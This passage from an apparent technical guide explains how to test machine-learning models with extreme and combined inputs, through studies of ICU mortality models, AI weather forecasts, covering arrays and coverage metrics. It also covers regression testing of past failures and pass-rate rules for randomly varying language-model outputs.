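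The method is designed for inputs made of separate features, such as age and income. It is harder to use on images, because averaging the pixels of two photographs, one of a nearby pedestrian and one of a distant pedestrian, produces a double exposure rather than a pedestrian at a middle distance. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) avoids this problem by varying a description, such as the curve of a road, from which a program builds the input. The paper's tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of very similar inputs where the model handles one correctly and fails on the other.

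They tried it on a system that keeps a simulated car in its lane. When the system was well trained, nearly all the roads at which it began to fail were unrealistic, and civil engineers wouldn't build them. When it was poorly trained, many of these roads were realistic and within its operating conditions.

### Patients with extreme vital signs

Pias and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of measurements from intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained three main models on MIMIC-III, a dataset of 21,139 cases in which 13.2% of patients died. The first was logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of the measurements. The second was an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in time order. The third was a channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each kind of measurement separately. They also trained models on eICU, a second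 intensive-care dataset with 30,681 cases.

The usual held-out test used 15% of the data. For MIMIC-III, that is about 3,200 cases and 420 deaths, too few to include many examples of each dangerous condition, so Pias and colleagues built new cases. They started with five real survivors whose measurements were all healthy, and replaced one or more vital signs over the 48 hours with other values between the lowest and highest in the data. They varied blood pressure, blood glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature.

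This produced most of the 177,507 test cases. They changed one vital sign in 7,075 cases, two in 42,500 and several in 126,950. Another 970 varied the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate consciousness. The last 12 came from a search that changed a healthy patient's record step by step in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error.

Cases whose vital signs stayed at critical levels should get a high predicted risk of death. Two doctors reviewed only 18 cases, and the researchers inferred the other labels from published healthy ranges. It is debatable who can label an invented patient correctly. The table shows how many of the critical cases each model recognised.

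| Model | One vital sign at a critical level | Several at critical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Pias and colleagues reported that the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of injuries overall. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk near zero in 15 cases of severely impaired consciousness. For abnormally rapid breathing, it predicted an average risk of 0.05, below the 0.22 required to raise an alert.

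Several models built from decision trees performed well on the original test data but often barely reacted when vital signs became critical. The researchers also tested a neural network that predicts five-year survival of breast cancer. Earlier studies on the original data commonly report 90% accuracy for patients who died, but the network classified only 48.9% of the constructed cases correctly. When the researchers changed only the tumour size, the network raised no alert at any size.

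These problems arose partly because many vital signs are dangerous at both ends of their range. Very slow and very rapid breathing, for example, should both raise the predicted risk. In logistic regression, risk can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases, so the model raised the predicted risk at no more than one end of each range. The LSTM raised it at both ends for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, but not for the other vital signs. A tester who checked only high values would have missed about half of them.

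The invented failure rates for the pedestrian detector rise as more extremes combine. Both LSTMs, however, recognised more patients with several abnormal vital signs than with one, probably because the additional signs provided more information. Logistic regression did much worse on patients with several, partly because it associated higher values of 13 of the 17 measurements with lower risk. A tester therefore can't assume that corner cases are harder than edge cases, or skip the edge cases because a model has passed the corner cases.

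Retraining with more examples of patients who died, including artificial ones, helped little and sometimes made the results worse. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, responded to more of the dangerous ranges but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

Pias and colleagues measured what they call *responsiveness*, which they distinguish from the robustness that adversarial examples test. They made large changes that should have altered the model's answer, whereas an adversarial change is small and shouldn't affect it. A model that ignores a vital sign is perfectly robust to small changes in it, so developers who aim only for robustness may make a model less responsive.

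The size of the test set is misleading, because nearly all the mortality cases were derived from five real patients. Some cases may also be unrealistic, since a patient whose temperature stays dangerously low for two days would probably have other abnormal signs. The percentages also depend on the mixture of cases the researchers built. Even so, predicting a near-zero risk for a severely impaired patient is a serious fault, however rare such patients are.

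### Record-breaking weather

Testers of AI weather models can use real weather extremes instead of inventing them. These models learn from decades of past weather, while physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A day hotter than any in the training data tests whether what the AI models learned still applies.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record separately for each location and calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although neighbouring locations often recorded the same event.

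The AI models mostly made smaller errors than HRES over all the data, but HRES did better on record-breaking events, almost regardless of how far ahead the forecast was. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

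However, selecting cases by their outcome can produce part of this pattern. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 38°C and a 10% chance of reaching 42°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 38.4°C. If the tester looks only at days when the record was broken, this forecast is 3.6 degrees too low, while a model that always predicts 42°C looks perfect. Over all such days, the mean squared error is 1.44 for the first model and 14.4 for the second. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

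Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a second comparison on cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But in October 2026, Zhang and three other researchers published *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking depended heavily on the scoring method. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third AI model, Aurora, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. HRES tended to do best when they scored only the extremes that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that emphasised extremes but also counted false alarms.

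The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly predictions of records that didn't happen. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so it favours models that predict fewer records. Scoring only observed records has the opposite bias. The better choice for a warning service depends on how harmful a missed heatwave is compared with a needless warning.

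Newer AI systems forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of a single value. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent for 2022, and scored every case whether or not a record was broken. The AI systems did better for heat and cold almost everywhere, and their advantage for heat grew as the margin over the old record increased. For wind, the advantage shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts. When the researchers compared single-value forecasts for 2020, changing the dataset they treated as the true weather could reverse the ranking. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found that AI systems forecast record heat better, and confirmed this with measurements from weather stations.

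The single-value AI models predict too few records, but the later studies weaken the broader claim that AI forecasts fail beyond the range of past weather. They also show how a test made only of extreme outcomes can mislead. A test of the pedestrian detector can mislead in the same way. If every dark image in the test contains a pedestrian, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every dark image gets a perfect score, so the tester also needs dark images of empty streets.

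### Extremes for language models

A language model's input is text, so the tester first has to decide what can be extreme about it. Length is the simplest factor. A model can take in only a limited number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which it divides text, so the tester can apply boundary value analysis by submitting texts one token below the limit, exactly at it and one token above it. Above the limit, the program should show an error or a notice that it has cut the text, and shouldn't silently drop the opening instructions. The model's answers may get worse well before the limit, so the tester also has to search for the length at which this happens.

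The number of turns in a conversation can also affect performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, the average performance of 15 models was 39% lower than when they received the full instructions at once. Performance fell even with two turns, so a tester who tried only very long conversations would have missed where the drop begins. The models are now old, and the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

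A tester can rank languages, which have no natural order, by how much text in each was available for training, and treat those with the least text as one extreme. Asking the model the same questions in common and rare languages then shows how much the language affects its answers.

Two ordinary instructions can make a difficult test case when they conflict. For example, a developer might tell a model to answer only in English, and a user might ask for a reply in French. The tester needs a rule for which instruction should take priority before deciding whether the model has failed.

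### Extreme inputs in banking guidance

American bank regulators used to explicitly recommend testing models with extreme inputs. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use. They described testing as an integral part of developing a model, and told banks to test extreme input values to find the limits within which a model works.

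The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The passage on testing in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests using data from outside the training sample or from a different period, comparing alternative assumptions and checking data quality. It doesn't mention extreme inputs, though a later passage lists "outlier analysis" among the ways to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. The regulators expect more rigorous testing of complex and important models, but let the banks choose the methods.

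The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize them merely for not following it. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers other AI models and conventional statistical models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

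## Combinations of extreme values

Boundary value analysis sets one factor at a time to an extreme value and keeps the others ordinary, so it can't find a failure that occurs only when two factors are extreme at once. A detector may find an adult in near darkness and a small child in daylight, but miss a small child in near darkness.

### Why each extreme can pass and the pair fail

Suppose the detector gives each image a score and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 5. An ordinary pedestrian scores 10. Near darkness takes off 3 points because the person stands out less from the background, and a small child loses 3 because the figure covers fewer pixels. Either condition alone leaves a score of 7, which is enough, but the effects add up, so a small child in near darkness scores 4 and is missed. Because the detector passes the test for each condition alone, a tester would have to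 record the scores to see that each one brings the detector closer to failing.

The two conditions can also *interact*, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. Perhaps the detector relies on outlines to find adults in the dark and on the colour of clothing to find children in daylight. It then misses a small child in the dark, whose outline is too small and whose clothing has no visible colour. Even the scores from single-factor tests don't predict this failure.

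The detector's four factors with three levels each give only 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so a tester could try them all. But each added factor multiplies that number. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. Most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

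### Covering arrays

A *t-way combination* is a particular choice of levels for $t$ factors together. "Near darkness and a small child" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and adding "running" makes it a 3-way combination, or triple. With $k$ factors of $v$ levels each, the number of t-way combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t$$

For the detector, this gives 6 × 9 = 54 pairs and 4 × 27 = 108 triples. Of the 54 pairs, 24 are the pairs of extremes counted earlier and 30 include at least one ordinary level.

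Every test case sets all four factors, so it contains six pairs. Nine cases can therefore cover all 54 pairs if no pair is repeated. A *covering array* is a list of test cases in which every t-way combination appears at least once. The following array covers every pair exactly once.

| Case | Light | Distance | Walking speed | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | middle | walking | ordinary |
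| 2 | ordinary | very close | standing still | very tall adult |
| 3 | ordinary | very far | running | small child |
| 4 | near darkness | middle | standing still | small child |
| 5 | near darkness | very close | running | ordinary |
| 6 | near darkness | very far | walking | very tall adult |
| 7 | glare | middle | running | very tall adult |
| 8 | glare | very close | walking | small child |
| 9 | glare | very far | standing still | ordinary |

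Each factor's level is 0 for ordinary, 1 for the low extreme or 2 for the high extreme. The nine cases cover every combination of light ($a$) and distance ($b$). Speed is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 3, and height is the remainder when $a+2b$ is divided by 3. In case 4, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so speed and height are both 1, which means a small child standing still.

Eight of the nine cases combine three extremes, and together they contain all 24 pairs of extremes but only 8 of the 32 triples. The one small child in near darkness is standing still, so a detector that misses small children only when they run in the dark passes all nine cases. Covering all 108 triples of levels takes 27 cases. To build them, the tester can number each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2, list every combination of light, distance and speed, and set height to the remainder when their sum is divided by 3. The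 tester needs all 81 cases only to cover every combination of four levels.

The saving is much larger with more factors. For $k$ factors with $v$ levels each, an array that covers every combination of $t$ factors needs at least $v^t$ tests, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $v^t \log k$ (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, 2010). Ten settings that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover all the triples. For the device with 20 inputs, 180 tests cover all the pairs. Free software such as ACTS, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), generates the arrays. Choosing levels at random also covers the combinations eventually, but takes more tests. With 10 factors of four levels each, an array of 151 tests covers every triple, while random choice takes more than 900.

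A covering array can also help the tester find the cause of a failure. Suppose that only case 4 fails and that the same conditions always produce the same result. Near darkness alone can't be the cause, because cases 5 and 6 passed in near darkness. The same reasoning rules out small children alone (cases 3 and 8) and people standing still alone (cases 2 and 9). The cause must be a combination of conditions in case 4, and the tester can find it by changing one of its factors at a time.

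### How many factors real software failures involve

Covering all triples is a sensible goal only if few failures need four or more conditions. Researchers at NIST investigated this between 1999 and 2004 by reading failure reports and counting how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure.

In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn analysed 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions involved in the failure. One report described a ventilator that could fail when two conditions occurred together, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute.

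In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002), Kuhn and Reilly examined 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores and processes scientific data. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions to occur.

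| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more. Some well-known disasters needed only one condition. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's.

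The percentages vary enough to affect a test plan. Testing all pairs of values would have caught nearly all the medical device failures but missed 30% of the server bugs. In a later set of network-security failures included in the 2010 guide, only 17% were triggered by a single condition and 62% by at most two.

The counts also have errors in both directions. Kuhn and Reilly note that developers may have found the easier bugs first, which would leave complicated ones out of the databases. But server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when only one or two may have mattered. The medical figures leave out two-thirds of the recalls. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies have found that covering 4-way to 6-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did, but this doesn't guarantee that testers will find all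 the faults in another program.

The structure of computer code may explain why few failures need many conditions. A program might contain a faulty line that runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Any input that meets both conditions will reach the fault, whatever its other values. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues includes a count of 7,685 such decision points in aircraft software. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two.

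### Whether the rule applies to learned models

The explanation doesn't apply to a trained network, which has no faulty line of code that runs only when two conditions hold. The network's output usually depends on the whole image, and nothing in its design limits how many factors can jointly affect that output.

A single test also reveals less about a detector than about the program. In the program, every input with low pressure and high volume reaches the fault, so one test of that pair is enough. A detector that misses 30% of small children in near darkness passes a single test of the pair 70% of the time. Testing it on nine different images gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 images without a miss, by the rule of three. It is therefore better to use each row of a covering array to specify a batch of images, and nine batches of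 300 make 2,700 images. Even then, every small child in near darkness would be standing still at a middle distance, so the bound wouldn't apply to such children in general.

Only experiments can show whether a few factors explain most failures of learned models. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict how a model performs under three or four changes to the input from its results under one or two. The changes, such as blur or added brightness, don't affect the right answer. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including "none", give 216 settings. One leaves the input alone, 15 apply one change, 75 apply two and 125 apply three.

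If changes to the input act independently, the tester can estimate a model's success rate under a combination of them by multiplying its success rates under each one. A model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three changes should be right about 50% of the time under all three. TestifAI, a testing tool, measures success rates for single changes and pairs, and checks whether the rates for pairs match the products of the single rates. If they don't, a second model is trained on those results to predict the rates for larger combinations. On four image tasks and one text task, the aggregate prediction error for combinations of three and four changes was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model.

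That result suggests that, for these tasks, testers can learn much about larger combinations from performance on pairs. But an aggregate error can be small even if the prediction for one setting is badly wrong. In the invented failure rates used earlier, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians with one extreme, 5% with two and 30% with three. Multiplying the success rates for single extremes predicts failure rates of about 2% for two and 3% for three. A tester who saw the 5% could tell that the extremes don't act independently, but couldn't infer the 30%. And tests of pairs can't reveal a failure that occurs only when three conditions meet.

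### Passing the extremes and failing in between

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) directly measured combined failures in vision-language models, language models that also accept images. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and changed each photograph in five ways, including blur and compression, and the wording in five ways, including typing errors and stray spaces. Each change had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. Four models produced about 2.6 million answers.

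For two of the models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, Wan and Wang selected the questions that each model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The models got 26–29% of these questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, while only 0.3–0.6% of comparable correct answers changed, so random variation explains little of the result.

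Those percentages count a question as affected if it failed at least once in 400 attempts. Fewer than 0.6% of the attempts failed, so a user would encounter such failures far less often than the percentages suggest. Failures spread this thinly are also easy to miss in testing.

Testing only the strongest combinations missed many of these failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 11–14% still failed another combination. In one example, a slight blur and moderate misspelling together changed the model's answer to a question about colour from "Black" to "Brown", although every maximum-strength combination passed. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately. Strong misspelling may alter different letters from mild misspelling, so a sentence with more errors isn't always harder for the model. A tester who relies on extremes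 assumes that difficulty rises steadily towards the limit.

Covering arrays did even worse. With a limit of 25 combinations per question, pairwise arrays found 53–57% of the affected questions, compared with 65–68% when starting with the strongest changes. Starting with the combinations on which other models had failed worked best, finding about 80%.

The arrays did badly partly because Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the wording change, as four separate factors. An array of 25 cases covers every pair of levels, but a failure caused by mild blur and moderate misspelling involves all four factors. If the altered photograph were one factor and the altered wording another, the same failure would involve only two factors, but covering every pair would take all 400 cases. Whether a failure counts as 2-way or 4-way therefore depends on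 how the tester describes the inputs.

### Measuring which combinations a dataset contains

A tester can also check existing data for missing combinations. If $D^t$ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in dataset $D$, and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones, the dataset's *combinatorial coverage* is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". The nine-case array covers 54 of 54 pairs, or 100%, but only 36 of 108 triples, or 33%. In an example with four on-off factors, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, find 19 of 24 possible pairs in a test set, which is 79%. The five missing pairs tell the tester which cases to add.

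For machine learning, the more useful comparison is often between two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a coverage measure for this purpose. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another:

$$SDCC^t(A, B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

Here $A$ might be the test data and $B$ the training data. The numerator is the number of combinations in $A$ but not in $B$. Suppose the detector's test set contains all 54 pairs, but its training set lacks two of them, a small child in near darkness and a very distant pedestrian in glare. The result is 2/54, or 3.7%. If the tester swaps the datasets, the result is 0, because every pair in the training set also appears in the test set.

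Both measures record only whether a combination appears. One image of a small child in near darkness counts as much as 10,000, so a model trained on data with full pairwise coverage could still miss every such child, as detector B did. A developer can instead require a minimum number of images for each pair, but then has to decide how many are enough.

### Rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested whether unseen combinations are harder for a model. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from MNIST and rotated 10,000 images by 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees. The network correctly classified 99% of new upright digits, 44% of those rotated by 45 degrees and 17% of those rotated by 90 degrees.

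They described each image by four factors. The first was the digit itself, and the second was whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. The third was the average pixel value, divided into four levels. For the fourth, they used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the image. They reduced the compressed images to points on a square and divided the square into 25 regions, so that images the autoencoder represents similarly tend to fall in the same region.

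Each image contained six pairs of levels. Cody and colleagues separated the images whose six pairs had all occurred in the upright data from those with at least one pair that had not.

| Rotation | Images with all pairs seen | Accuracy | Images with an unseen pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
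| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

(The table omits 75 degrees because the published counts for that angle don't add up to 10,000.)

At every angle shown, the network did much worse on images with an unseen pair. At 60 and 90 degrees, it was about as accurate on these images as random guessing among ten digits. The particular pair mattered too. When Cody and colleagues instead set aside every image from any region that contained an unseen pair, the difference at 45 degrees shrank to 55% versus 39%, and at the steepest angles it reversed.

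The method selected harder test cases but missed most of the failures. At 45 degrees, the network got about 4,240 of the "seen" images wrong and about 1,380 of the others, so three-quarters of the errors involved only familiar pairs. Rotation made the digits hard to classify, and the four factors captured only part of its effect. Two of those factors come from the label, so a tester has to label the images before sorting them.

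The hard cases worked poorly as training data. Retraining the network only on rotated images with unseen pairs didn't improve its average accuracy, and mixing such images into a random training sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. The cases that best expose a weakness therefore aren't necessarily the best ones for fixing it.

### The dispute over coverage

Cody and colleagues also wanted to answer Li and three co-authors, who in 2019 had criticized coverage measures based on a neural network's internal state. One example is DeepCT. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it tracks the combinations of neuron activity that tests have produced and generates new inputs to reach the missing ones.

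Li's group objected that most possible combinations come from adversarial inputs, so a tester who tries to cover them all will spend most of their effort on inputs that never occur naturally. The group also found, in its first experiments with natural inputs, that a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of inputs the network got wrong.

Cody and colleagues reply to the first objection by comparing two real datasets. This works for their measure because unnatural combinations never enter the calculation. They answer the second objection, that coverage doesn't track error, with the results for rotated digits. As the angle rose from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell steadily, and the share of pairs in the upright data that were missing from the rotated data rose from 0 to 28%. They regard this as clear evidence against the objection.

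That conclusion is too strong. Li's group measured activity inside networks, while Cody and colleagues measured features of the data. They argue that describing the data amounts to looking at a network's input layer, but a digit's label and its autoencoder region aren't values in that layer. Their result shows that one kind of coverage can track error, but it doesn't change the finding about neurons.

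The correlation is also based on seven angles, and any quantity that rises with rotation would correlate with accuracy across them. It appeared in only one direction of the comparison. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright data, which seems the more natural warning sign, moved between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. The correlation also disappeared without the autoencoder region, which the researchers had added because the other factors barely change when a digit is rotated. A tester who doesn't already know what makes the new data difficult may not think to include the right factor.

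Two of the same researchers later tried other kinds of data in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), using six small public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. For three types of classifier, they measured how many training combinations were missing from the correctly classified test cases and how many from the incorrectly classified ones. A large difference would suggest that coverage can anticipate errors, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset.

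They then tried *metric learning*, which re-describes the data so that members of different classes lie further apart. For each dataset and combination size, they compared the best of three such methods with the original description. The difference grew in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed about the same in 5 and shrank in 3, all three with the rice data.

Group size may account for part of these differences. A smaller group of cases contains fewer combinations, so it lacks more of the combinations in the training data. A classifier that is 90% accurate makes one error for every nine correct answers, so its errors will usually seem less well covered even if they are scattered at random. Cody and Freeman found that the difference tended to be larger for more accurate classifiers, as would be expected if group size contributed to it.

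The evidence supports using coverage to find gaps in data, but not to predict a model's error rate. NIST and Virginia Tech are developing it mainly to find such gaps. Their joint project, described in NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, aims to measure whether a test environment covers the conditions that a system such as a self-driving car may meet. The project held a workshop in September 2024 with staff from agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and offered a course on these methods in 2025. Its materials include exercises with CoDEX, a tool for exploring coverage.

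### Choosing factors and excluding impossible combinations

A covering array guarantees coverage only of the factors that the tester includes. None of the 81 cases would include the umbrellas from the earlier example unless a pedestrian happened to carry one. Testers can start with the conditions named in the specification and add others that plausibly affect the model, such as the contrast between clothing and background.

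Adding levels increases the number of test cases much more than adding factors does. A fifth factor with three levels raises the smallest pairwise array for the detector from 9 cases to 11, while giving each factor six levels instead of three raises the minimum for covering triples from 27 cases to 216. So it is usually better to include many factors with few levels than a few factors with many levels, and to add levels only where the model's behaviour changes quickly. ACTS can also cover triples for a few important factors and pairs for the rest.

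Two levels of the same factor can never occur in the same test case. The detector's light factor treats near darkness and glare as alternatives, so no case in the array shows a dark street with dazzling headlights. To include one, the tester has to split the factor in two, for example into background light (near darkness, street lighting or daylight) and glare (none, headlights or low sun).

This split creates an impossible pair, because the low sun can't shine in near darkness. Testers exclude such pairs with *constraints*, rules that specify which combinations the program should avoid. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints reduce the number of combinations from 36 to 34.

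The tester should specify the constraints before generating the array. In the nine-case array, each pair appears only once, so deleting a case because one of its pairs is impossible would also remove five other pairs. A program given the constraint can place those five pairs in other cases.

Constraints should exclude only combinations that can't happen. A small child running across a dark road is rare, but the carmaker builds the array to find out what the detector does in such cases. Other combinations are possible but too dangerous to stage, such as a person running very close in front of a moving car. If the carmaker excludes that pair and covers the rest, its coverage is 53 out of 53, or 100%. If the pair stays on the list as untested, coverage is 53 out of 54, and readers can see what is missing. The carmaker could then test the pair in a simulator, if the simulated scene is realistic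 enough.

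## Turning a model's past failures into tests

With boundary values and covering arrays, a tester has to guess which conditions are hard for a model. A failure that has already happened requires no guess. The tester can store it as a *regression test*, a case to rerun on each new version to see whether behaviour has got worse or an old failure has returned. ("Regression" here means getting worse, and has nothing to do with logistic regression.)

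### From a report to a stored test

A carmaker can learn of its pedestrian detector's failures from test drivers, from reviewers who watch recordings, and from its logs. A test driver might report that, on a wet evening, the car didn't brake for a child in the road beside a parked van, so the driver had to. The carmaker could also search its logs for moments when a driver braked hard while the detector was reporting nobody. That search won't find cases where the detector missed a child who stayed on the pavement, because the driver had no need to brake. The failures a carmaker collects therefore aren't a fair sample of all its detector's failures.

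The tester first tries to reproduce the miss by running the same version of the detector on the recorded frames. If the detector finds the child this time, the fault may be in the code that connects it to the brakes. To reproduce a language model's failure, the tester needs the whole conversation, the developer's instructions, any documents the program looked up and the exact version of the model. The version can be hard to establish because, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, companies that host language models rarely disclose version identifiers or detailed changes. A developer therefore can't always tell whether a different output comes from a change to the model or from ordinary randomness.

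Next, the tester cuts the case down to the conditions that trigger the failure. The recording shows near darkness, rain, a van and a child in a dark coat. The tester recreates the scene in a simulator and changes one thing at a time. If the detector still misses the child without the rain and the van, but finds the child in daylight or in a white coat, the trigger is a dark coat in near darkness. A later failure on the simpler case is easier to interpret. The tester should also keep the original recording, in case the simulated child is hard to detect for some other reason.

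Someone then has to determine the correct answer, ideally by drawing a box around the child without seeing the detector's output. Some reported failures turn out at this stage to be wrong labels. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) lists telling wrong labels from real model faults among the main difficulties of improving a model from its failures, and notes that a badly formatted prompt can also look like a fault in the model.

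The tester also needs a pass criterion. The detector could pass if its box overlaps the labelled one sufficiently in every frame where the car still had time to stop. A language model can word a good answer in many ways, so its criterion should list what the answer must and mustn't contain instead of requiring exact wording.

Besides the input and the correct answer, the stored record should include the test run, the score, whether a human reviewer confirmed the failure and whether it has come back since the repair, as in Meng's (2026) *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*. Meng tried this on a digital receptionist in a financial institution's lobby, using 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The 81 answers averaged 23.15 points out of 24, but for five questions the scores in the best and worst languages differed by at least 3 points,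 and in one case by 9. An automatic judge labelled some of the low-scoring answers "excellent", which is a good reason to have people confirm failures. The pilot was small, and Meng doesn't claim that the method has reduced failures.

Finally, the tester reruns the stored cases whenever a change could affect the output. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases that includes past failures and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompts or the documents that the program searches. An assistant can start giving wrong answers because someone has updated a manual, even if the code is unchanged.

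Developers can automate this step with a gate that blocks a release when a test fails. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested such a gate by damaging the prompt of a program that handles support tickets, using 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt reduced the share of outputs that complied with policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked the release. It also blocked a subtler change that reduced compliance by 8 points on one dataset and 2 on the other. Two points is about one ticket in 60, so a gate this strict will probably block some harmless changes too.

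### Pass rates for random outputs

A language model's outputs are partly random, so it can pass a stored case on one run and fail it on the next, whereas a detector normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image. Developers can set the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that outputs may still vary slightly because of hardware arithmetic and how servers batch requests.

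The tester therefore runs each case several times and requires a minimum number of passes. Suppose the rule is at least 19 passes in 20 runs. A model that passes a single run with probability $q$ meets it with probability

$$q^{20} + 20\,q^{19}(1-q)$$

where the first term covers 20 passes and the second covers exactly 19.

| True pass rate | Chance of passing one run | Chance of at least 19 passes in 20 |
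|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 80% | 7% |

A model that fails a case a fifth of the time will usually pass a single run, but will rarely pass a test of 20 runs. The rule also rejects a model with a true pass rate of 99% about 1.7% of the time. With 200 such cases, each release would produce about three false alarms, so the tester should rerun a failed case before blocking the release.

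Repeated runs also matter when collecting failures. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts wrongly 5% of the time. Running each prompt once produces about 50 failures. If the tester reruns those 50 prompts, the same model will get about 47 right. A developer who had edited the model's instructions between the two runs might well believe the edit had fixed nearly everything.

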